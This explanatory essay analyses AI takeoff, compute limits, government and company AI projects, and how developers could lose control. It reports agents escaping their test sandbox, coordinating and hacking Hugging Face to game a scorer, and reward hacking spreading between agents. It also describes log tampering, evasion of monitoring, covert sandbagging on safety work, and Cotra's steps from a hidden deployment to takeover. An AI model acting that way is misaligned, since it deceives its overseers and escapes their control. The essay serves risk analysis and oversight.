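Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, all set to 1 at today's level. If ρ is negative, labour can't fully replace compute, and without more compute even unlimited labour can't raise the pace above 2^(−1/ρ). With ρ at −0.4, an estimate for American manufacturing, the limit is about 6 times today's pace. With ρ at −0.2 it is 32 times, and at −0.1 it is about 1,000. Most economists' estimates for other industries would rule out a very large explosion.

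The Forethought note argues that AI research is different because more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, and cleverer researchers design better experiments and stop the bad ones early. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's compute, so the world could run fewer experiments close to their size. Algorithms kept improving anyway, which weakens the sceptical reply that only experiments of that size count and that more efficient software doesn't allow more of them. The note puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, a range in which a shortage of compute would hardly slow the early stages. It gives a 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware.

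*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well compute can replace researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, and how far the companies shifted towards compute indicates how well it can replace people. The measure is the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when two inputs can largely replace each other and below 1 when each depends on the other. Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 when they counted raw compute, which would allow an intelligence explosion. When they counted experiments near the size of the largest models, they got −0.10, which is effectively zero and implies that extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

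We can't tell which of these results is right from only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, and they warn that the second result could be badly wrong if this ratio changed. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute "mixed" for a similar reason. Nobody outside the companies knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

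There are other limits besides compute. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that the parts of research that AI does badly could hold back the rest. If AI did nine-tenths of the work 100 times faster and people did the remaining tenth at the old speed, research overall would go only about nine times faster. That remaining share is shrinking quickly, at least at Anthropic, which reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Time is another limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can't become infinitely fast unless the time for each round of improvement keeps shrinking towards zero, and a large training run currently takes three months or more.

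Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure how close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself. They estimate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or training compute if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. The figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and it is rising. If the loop does become self-sustaining, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* finds that AI progress over a year could easily be three times faster than now, and might be ten times faster, even with no new compute.

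A software explosion needs no new chips, but that doesn't put it within reach of someone who has only a few. In Ord's version of the standard model, AI labour is compute multiplied by software efficiency, which gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Here C is the compute available and δ is a constant for research productivity. Progress can accelerate while C stays fixed, but its speed still depends on C. If λ were 1, a group with 1,000 H100e would take 1,740 times as long as OpenAI with its end-2025 fleet to make the same progress from the same starting model. If λ were 0.5, meaning that extra researchers added much less, the group would still take about 42 times as long, or three and a half years to match a month's progress at OpenAI. It would progress faster if it could copy other people's discoveries.

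An AI with no operator would also be handicapped by its lack of human staff. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. A company has staff for those tasks, so its research can start to accelerate before AI can do everything. A rogue AI would have to become able to do them itself, hire people or trick them into doing the work, or go without.

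A very fast takeoff is therefore much more likely to start in a large fleet, whichever side is right about experiments. The bottleneck debate matters more for what a small group could get afterwards. If a large developer's software became 100,000 times more efficient to run and someone stole it, the thief's 1,000 chips could do as much as 100 million chips do today.

### The case that modest hardware is enough

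Some dangerous uses of AI need very little computation. In Ord's revised argument, for example, a user needs only a few good answers about a weapon. This assumes that the user is held back by a lack of knowledge. An AI running on one server can explain a laboratory procedure, but someone still has to carry it out.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues more broadly in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that a single gaming graphics card could probably run a human-level AI at human speed. He reasons that a well-designed program shouldn't need more computation than the brain uses, which he puts at no more than about 10^14 operations per second. That is close to what Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card can do and about a tenth of an H100's peak. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, but Byrnes estimates that what it has learned comes to at most 100 billion bits, or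 about 12 gigabytes, which fits in the card's memory.

His figure would allow about ten human-level AIs per H100, not far from the 15 digital workers that Epoch AI estimated for GPT-5. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because Epoch AI counted only tasks that GPT-5 could already do, but it makes his estimate look less strange.

The brain is a very uncertain guide, though. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21. One H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, so 10^21 would take about a million of them. The memory needed is also uncertain, but if an AI had to store one byte for every synapse, it would need the memory of more than 1,000 H100s.

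Both estimates also assume that someone has found the right software, which Carlsmith says may be very hard to create. Byrnes's essay discusses the opposing view that the first human-level AIs will barely work on the world's biggest clusters, and that this matters more than how efficient they become later. The two views are compatible if efficiency improves after the first success. If the first such AI needed 1,000 H100s per copy, and its hardware needs then fell as fast as AI prices have been falling, 13-fold a year, a copy would fit on a gaming card about three and a half years later. It would take longer in practice, because part of the fall in prices comes from cheaper chips. Each card would also do only about one person's work, so a large workforce would still need thousands of cards.

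## How could a well-resourced company lose control of its AI?

If a large developer loses control of an AI inside its own systems, the AI already has within reach the chips it would need to do much research or run a large workforce, and it is probably one of the most capable models in the world. An AI that escapes from a small group's server would have to find more chips first.

Large developers often use their strongest models for months before the public can. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave those dates in a reply to a critic, reproduced in AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Other models are never released, including the research prototype behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face.

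These models work on the company's own systems. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), agents can usually use the same tools as the employee they work for, because they get less done if they keep stopping to ask permission. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that a misaligned model was more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use than through customers' use.

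Rare faults also become regular when a company runs many agents. Someone with ten agents will probably never see a fault that appears once in 10,000 runs, but a company that does a million runs a day would see it about 100 times a day. Stopping to investigate can mean losing ground to competitors. Amodei wrote that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back.

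### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it includes in customers' versions. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions and began to share discoveries and divide up the work.

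OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the rogue AI attack on Hugging Face. They identified about 1,200 agents that had been in contact and had sent about 70,000 messages. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. The agents soon found a way to produce the answers without doing the work, but their messages and reasoning show that they expected the automatic scorer to reject those answers. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent got its answer.

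Some agents refused to join the attack and called it unethical. Another wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm a real company's systems, but carried on after a second agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data. By 19 July, agents had gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

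OpenAI took about a week to find out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face, which used an open model in its defence, disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and by the following day staff had traced the attack to their agents. They had missed earlier chances to catch the problem. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the test itself, but the people on call advised that it need not be stopped.

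OpenAI then locked away the prototype's weights. It also paused reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it planned to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also extended automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning to its tests. After the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

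OpenAI already had much of the protection that could have prevented the attack, but had not applied it to its own experiments. When it reran the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

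The attack itself needed little compute. Running 1,200 agents normally takes about 80 H100e. These agents probably used more because they reasoned at unusual length, but a small group could still have afforded a fleet of roughly that size, though it could not have trained the model. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and large developers will then no longer have this particular advantage.

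OpenAI's case is the best documented of several. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents over the summer, and *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) points to one at Google. Four of the five developers with the most compute have therefore had agents break into systems without permission.

### How often agents cheat, and how cheating spreads

The July attack was an extreme case of reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Reward hacking is common. The Decoder reported that every frontier model AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

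In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates across 25 scenarios. Most of the figures below come from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, and the rate for Gemini 4 Neon comes from Gray Swan's own tracker. The last column shows how many of 1,200 agents would cheat, on average, if each had one opportunity.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate | Cheats among 1,200 agents |
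|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 49 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 49 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | 96 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% | 611 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | 754 |

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot also did badly. That supports the view that the leading companies take more care than the developers whose models a small group would download. But resources evidently don't guarantee a well-behaved model, since the two worst results in the table belong to companies with more than 600,000 H100e each, and the results for Google's two models differ nearly eightfold.

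Even the best rate is not very reassuring, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day, as Gray Swan points out in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and small rates add up. The 0.8% may also be an underestimate. OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises tests than it did for the previous Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The ranking is probably more reliable than the rates. In a study described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that scored better on a test of whether they respect warnings also tended to do better in real use.

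A few agents cheating matters more if other agents copy them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents were given programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

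Catching cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw the cheats in the record then cheated. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheat, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

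Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and all of them used programming problems with the same kind of flaw. The networks ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so cheating doesn't inevitably spread this way. A developer that tests each agent separately could still badly underestimate what a thousand of them will do together.

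### From a rogue deployment to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped to investigate the July attack, fears that it could be one of the last clear warnings. Her concern is rogue deployments, in which copies of a model run inside a developer's own systems without its authorisation or oversight. She describes how one could grow:

1. Agents set up a lasting, hidden deployment inside an AI company.
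2. They compromise the systems that should detect and remove them.
3. The company keeps supplying compute and building more capable models, which join the deployment and expand it.
4. The company hands more of its operations and research to the compromised systems.
5. The agents gain effective control of the company and of the AI it develops next.
6. Governments and militaries have come to depend on the same systems, and the agents use that dependence to seize power.

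In late August 2026, Cotra expected that in about six months, around the end of February 2027, frontier agents would be able to set up the hidden deployment. She called the rest of the path plausible but gave no dates for it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small unauthorized deployment. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile Claude, and found that roughly one copy of a frontier model could run there unnoticed.

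Keeping a deployment hidden was much harder. The researcher expected Anthropic to catch a misbehaving model within days, or weeks at most, and the best internal models were little better than chance at distinguishing good plans for avoiding detection from bad ones. Agents have improved since the spring. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest level for hacking ability, and found that it evaded monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests. If a company relaxed its monitoring, Cotra's first step could well happen there on her schedule.

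To survive for long, the agents would have to defeat that monitoring. In July some of them tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions, though to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Rein finds that current models are still fairly bad at concealment and that the recent incidents left a lot of evidence. But The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that researchers whom METR and Redwood Research sent to OpenAI that summer, one from each, found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

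The cost of compute also limits how large a deployment agents could hide. A deployment on 0.01% of OpenAI's end-2025 fleet would have about 170 chips and 2,600 agents and cost around $400,000 a month at current rental prices. A company that spends billions a month might overlook that. At 1% of the fleet, the deployment would have about 260,000 agents and cost more than $40 million a month, and the cloud companies that own many of the chips would have their own records of the usage. To grow that large, the agents would need people to approve the growth or would have to disguise it as ordinary work.

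Newer models would also have to join the older ones. Vaid's results give some reason to doubt that they would do so automatically. When a new agent took over with only written notes from one that had seen a cheat accepted, it cheated on the next problem 39% of the time, compared with 32% for agents with no such history. Training can pass on habits more effectively than notes. After OpenAI's staff shut down the agents' improvised message board in early July, agents from a model that had trained while the board was in use built another within days. But a habit of leaving notes is very different from loyalty to a group of older models, and to instil that loyalty the agents would have to influence training without the researchers noticing.

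The researchers might be slow to notice if their AI assistants did poor safety work. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks and found that it met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the task was described as safety research, against 16% when it was described as improving capabilities. The model usually gave no sign that it was holding back, according to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI has no evidence that this was strategic, and suggests that the model may have found the tasks dubious but not wanted to refuse them openly. Whatever the reason, such underperformance would slow the research that a company needs to catch a rogue deployment.

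Of the steps in Cotra's sequence, handing over more work requires the least from the agents, because companies are doing it anyway. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, as thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports. It attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. People would not knowingly give that work to a compromised system, so the danger depends on the agents having already hidden that they are compromised.

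Agents that controlled a company's software would still not have its bank accounts, contracts or legal authority. If staff discovered the agents, managers could stop the machines, as OpenAI did in July at considerable cost. A cloud company could also cut off access to the chips. These limits weaken as a company comes to rely on AI for everything, because shutting down the AI would then shut down the business, and managers would rely on the same AI to tell them whether a shutdown was necessary.

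The last step is the most speculative. OpenAI used about 11% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so agents that controlled all of OpenAI's compute would still face rival companies and governments with far more. They would have to spread to those systems too, deceive the people running them, or gain power through something other than compute, such as weapons or political influence. Paul Christiano, a researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) that AI could have advantages in all of these areas. He sees a high risk of a takeover within three years and puts it at roughly even odds if developers build AI as fast as they can, though he presents these as subjective judgements.

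A takeover that requires several steps can be unlikely even if each step is fairly likely. If each of the five later steps had a 50% chance once the previous one had succeeded, a hidden deployment would lead to a takeover about 3% of the time. At 80% each, it would do so about a third of the time. These probabilities are invented, but they show how much the chance of a takeover depends on whether success at one stage makes the next one easy.

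The agents' goals may matter more than any single step. The July agents were trying to get a high score. Christiano notes that their attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, but that they had no ambition to take over and did not see humans as obstacles. An agent that is only trying to pass a test has little reason to run a company for years. But some of the July agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering passwords and access that might be useful to the group. If training strengthens that tendency, future agents could seek power even if nobody gave them a goal that requires it.

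### Can money and inspection prevent it?

The strongest reason to trust large developers is that they can afford precautions. OpenAI could pay for more monitoring, move staff to security and delay its largest training run. A small group would probably have no staff to spare. Large companies also have a lot to lose from a public disaster. Amodei lists several precautions that cost Anthropic business, including the delay to Mythos and biological safeguards strict enough to frustrate legitimate scientists. In November both OpenAI and Anthropic proposed ways to slow down.

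Their record is uneven, though. On 27 June OpenAI had an alarm, trained staff and the ability to stop the test, but the staff let it run. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic has disclosed that it once failed to monitor unrestricted agents that had access to sensitive resources. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn and argued that the companies are not nearly careful enough. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he blames their culture, and says a bigger safety budget or new rules would not be enough to fix it.

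Outside inspectors can check some of this. METR's study of four companies showed that inspectors can periodically assess a whole company, including its unreleased models, and METR considers this much more promising than testing each model when it is released. Inspectors can't assess a small group if they don't know it exists.

The inspectors' findings so far are only partly reassuring. In May METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They relied more on the models' limited capabilities than on Anthropic's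 safeguards and training, and that protection weakens as models become more capable. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged the risk from the July models low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Inspection also depends on the companies' cooperation. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. The summer inspection produced a 61-page report for OpenAI and a broad summary for the public. METR's study covered four companies but not SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.7 cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs.

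## What changes if the developer is a government?

A government could lose control of its AI in the same ways a company could, but outsiders would find it harder to inspect the project or switch it off, and the AI might be running weapons. Governments own only a small share of the world's AI compute today, but they could take charge of much more.

### What the US government owns

In 2019 governments and universities owned about 60% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) tracks. By 2025 they owned about 15%, while companies owned about 80%. The true public share may be lower, because companies publish less about their machines.

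The main civilian project in the United States is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to science. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes contributions from more than 15 agencies, including research grants, datasets and computing. The first Genesis supercomputer, Lux, opened in November 2026 with just over 4,000 AMD chips, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. Its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic works out to about 10,000 H100e, less than 1% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, and only half of its time goes to Genesis work. MeriTalk reported that Darío Gil, who leads the project, said in the spring that the federal government and universities did not have enough AI compute.

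The military has asked for far more. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion request for fiscal year 2027 to build secure data centres and fill them with government-owned chips. That is nearly 60% of OpenAI's expected compute spending for 2026, although OpenAI mostly rents its compute and the Pentagon would be buying the hardware.

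Congress may not provide all the money the Pentagon requested. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget counted on about $350 billion from a separate spending bill, and that leading Republicans on the spending committees have cast doubt on that bill. (Lackey's company sells AI software to the Pentagon.) A $4.2 billion request for "sovereign" AI infrastructure depends entirely on the bill, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*.

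### What it could direct

The five hyperscalers, which own most of the world's AI compute, are all subject to American law. The government already has contracts to use some of what they run. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies to use their AI in classified work, according to To Vima's *ΗΠΑ* (2026). Three of the seven, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, have AI developers that together used about 3.9 million H100e at the end of 2025. The agreements give the Pentagon access to models and tools, which is far less than control of the companies' compute.

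The government can also pressure a company that refuses its terms. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) recounts that Anthropic would not sign a contract unless the Pentagon promised not to use the company's AI for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain threat, which would have forced companies including Amazon and Google to cut ties with it. Anthropic rented most of its chips from those two companies, so it could have lost most of its compute. According to a Fortune article quoted on SoylentNews, the Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which requires companies to accept government contracts for goods that the president designates as critical.

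In March a judge blocked the label, Fortune reported. The Pentagon still expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). So a court can protect a company from this kind of pressure, at least for a while, but a developer that depends on rented chips is poorly placed to resist it.

Ownership would give the government the most power. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that it take half the stock of the largest AI companies. *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*, from Faster, Please!, criticises the plan as unlikely and premature. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) wants to go further than Sanders. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that building AGI might be better as a government project, though he did not think nationalisation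 very likely at the time.

### How much China has

Estimates of China's share of world AI compute run from about 5% to 14%, largely because they count different things.

| Estimate | China's share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Just over 5% | Chips that Chinese companies own, by computing speed |
| Europe 2031 | About 11% | Chips that Chinese companies own, by electrical power |
| ChinaTalk | About 14% | Owned, smuggled and remotely rented chips, by computing speed |

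The 11% figure comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which converts Epoch AI's data into gigawatts. Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work, so measuring in gigawatts makes China's share look larger. The forecast has that share rising to 15% by 2031, but China's share of actual computation might not rise too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

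ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is the best of the three estimates for judging what a state could use, because it includes smuggled and rented chips, which can run agents as well as any others. It estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100 chips, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A separate estimate based on what Chinese developers need came out almost the same. Rented chips make up about 1 million of the 2.8 million, and many of them are in Southeast Asia, where foreign owners or governments could cut off access.

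That leaves about 1.8 million H100 equivalents inside China, roughly what OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025. A reader of the article cited a Chinese government speech that put the total at 1.59 million petaflops. If that refers to the number format common in training, it comes to about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million above.

None of these estimates separates the Chinese state's chips from those of private companies. This distinction may matter less than in the United States, since China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. The government's AI Plus plan of August 2025 promotes AI use across industry and public services but does not set up a single national project to build the most capable model.

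### How a state project would differ from a company's

The clearest evidence on how the US government would run advanced AI is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which Trump signed in June 2026. It directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt the best models quickly and to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

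The Pentagon has an obvious reason for that rule. Emil Michael, the official in charge of its research, complained about depending on one provider that wanted to impose its own policies "in the middle of an operation". The rule also guards against a supplier that hackers have compromised. OpenAI stopped its agents in July by shutting down machines and locking away a model, but a developer that found a similar fault in a model the military was using would have to persuade officials before it could do the same. A cloud company would have no say over chips in a government-owned data centre.

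Secrecy would make mistakes harder to find. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, and OpenAI then let outside investigators in. A state laboratory could classify both such an incident and its investigation. NSPM-11 has a classified annex, and some Genesis Mission models will be classified too, according to FedScoop. Governments have inspectors and legislative committees with security clearances, but few have the expertise of a group such as METR. Rivals and the public also could not check their conclusions.

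Military AI can also do physical damage before anyone corrects it. The Pentagon asked Congress to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Michael told senators that the existing directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating". One system he described would try to hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch, which leaves a person very little time to approve the shot. Most such weapons run narrow software that could not plan an escape. The danger grows if general-purpose agents come to direct them, or if commanders rely on AI to understand a battle and can no longer tell when it is wrong.

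### Can rival states deter each other?

Governments also fear each other's AI projects, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this fear can act as a safeguard. A state that tries to build vastly superhuman AI puts everyone at risk if it loses control of the AI, and can dominate everyone else if it keeps control. The paper argues that other states would therefore sabotage the project, and that the threat of sabotage would deter any state from making an all-out bid for dominance.

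The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the major powers. Sabotage could mean a covert cyberattack that spoils a training run or, at the extreme, a missile strike on a data centre. To keep the threats from starting a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on clear steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what is happening inside them. Their plan for terrorists and small pariah states is instead to deny them chips and model weights.

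The nuclear comparison is weakest on timing. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a state would have to strike first, based on a forecast of what its rival's AI was about to become. The paper itself calls setting escalation thresholds and monitoring rival projects "wicked problems", meaning that they are open-ended and have no clear test of success. If AI research can accelerate on existing chips, there would be no new construction for satellites to detect. OpenAI took about a week to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know much less than the developer.

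A strike on a data centre might not achieve much, because the weights of a large model fit on a hard drive and destroying the data centre would not destroy the model. It would also be harder for China to threaten American compute than the reverse. The United States could take away about a third of China's compute by getting foreign cloud companies to stop renting to it, whereas China would have to disable many large sites on American soil. A missile attack on any of them could lead to nuclear war, so American leaders might not believe that China would go through with it.

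Covert hacking is a more believable threat, and AI is making it cheaper. A hacker might delay a project for weeks or months, and repeated delays would hurt it. But a state that is behind can more easily copy the leader's models. Michael told the senators that China was copying American models for a fraction of the price by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's outputs. A country that can stay within a year of the leader this way has less reason to risk a war.

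Deterrence works on deliberate choices, and no government chooses to lose control of its AI. A government threatened with sabotage might slow down, but it might equally hide its project and spread it over many sites, which its own inspectors would find harder to oversee. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues more generally that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The most useful part of the MAIM proposal is probably the openness about data centres, which would help other states notice an accident even without any threat of bombing.

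### Losing control and seizing power

In a coup, unlike in a loss of control, the AI may do exactly what its commander wants, while everyone else loses power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt one.

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. AI that replaced them could remove that check. Forethought gives the example of a military that buys robot soldiers in a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. Some of the robots would then carry out illegal orders.

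The loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive who had replaced the company's staff with obedient AI could tell the AI to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. That generation would do the same to its successors, until secretly loyal systems were running military equipment. Researchers have already built small-scale "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them.

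A leader with sole access to a far better model might not need loyal AI inside the army, because they could use the model to design new weapons or hack the army's existing robots. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

These scenarios require AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, and the first two also require institutions to deploy it widely. The actors most likely to meet these requirements are the same few companies and governments as in Cotra's account of a takeover by hidden agents. Both kinds of takeover are easiest for whoever has the best model, enough chips to run a huge number of copies, and a place in important institutions. A small group could run thousands of agents, but it would lack that place in institutions; no army would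 buy its robots from such a group, for example.

A coup could also lead to an AI takeover, since a misaligned AI might help a general seize power and then take it for itself. Plotters would avoid an obviously misaligned AI, so the danger comes from one that hides its misalignment. Auditors would look for secret loyalties and hidden misalignment in much the same places, including the model, its training data and its training code.

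Other precautions against losing control of AI could make a coup easier. An AI that always obeys its commander is less likely to escape human control, but it would also obey orders to help with a coup. Combining all the country's developers in one national project would end the race between them, but it would put the most capable AI under a handful of people. Forethought advises governments to avoid such a project unless they need it to reduce other risks, and to buy military AI from several suppliers. NSPM-11 also calls for several suppliers, but it bans company off-switches, which removes a possible check on officials as well as on the AI.

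### Would states take more care than companies?

States have some advantages over companies. They don't have to please investors or win customers, and they have long experience of guarding dangerous technology. NSPM-11 requires agencies to test their AI and be able to monitor and correct it. It also calls for more research on controllability and directs agencies to help private developers protect their models from theft. Most importantly, a government can order every developer in the country to stop at once, whereas a company that pauses alone may fall behind.

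The US government is currently using its power mainly to move faster on AI. NSPM-11 replaced a Biden-era memorandum, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting rapid adoption first. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) is more critical. Gil, whose Genesis Mission is a science programme rather than a weapons project, told FedScoop that the only failure mode he could see was "that we don't move fast enough".

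Neither the US nor the Chinese government is known to have trained a frontier model itself, so nobody can compare their safety records with OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Still, the argument that governments would be less careful than companies looks stronger for now. If the US government took over the American companies, they would stop racing each other, but the race with China would continue, and Michael puts the American lead at only six to twelve months. A government that believes this will find it hard to pause for a safety problem that might take half a year to fix, and it could keep the problem secret.

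## How soon do frontier capabilities reach small groups?

Emil Michael's estimate of a six-to-twelve-month American lead compared well-funded American developers with well-funded Chinese ones. A small group that had to train its own models would be years behind both. But several Chinese developers release the weights of their best models for free, and a group that downloads one is only as far behind as the company that made it. The capability lag is the time between the first frontier model with a capability and the first open-weight model that matches it. In 2026 most measurements of this lag were between four and ten months.

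### Why the largest developers usually get there first

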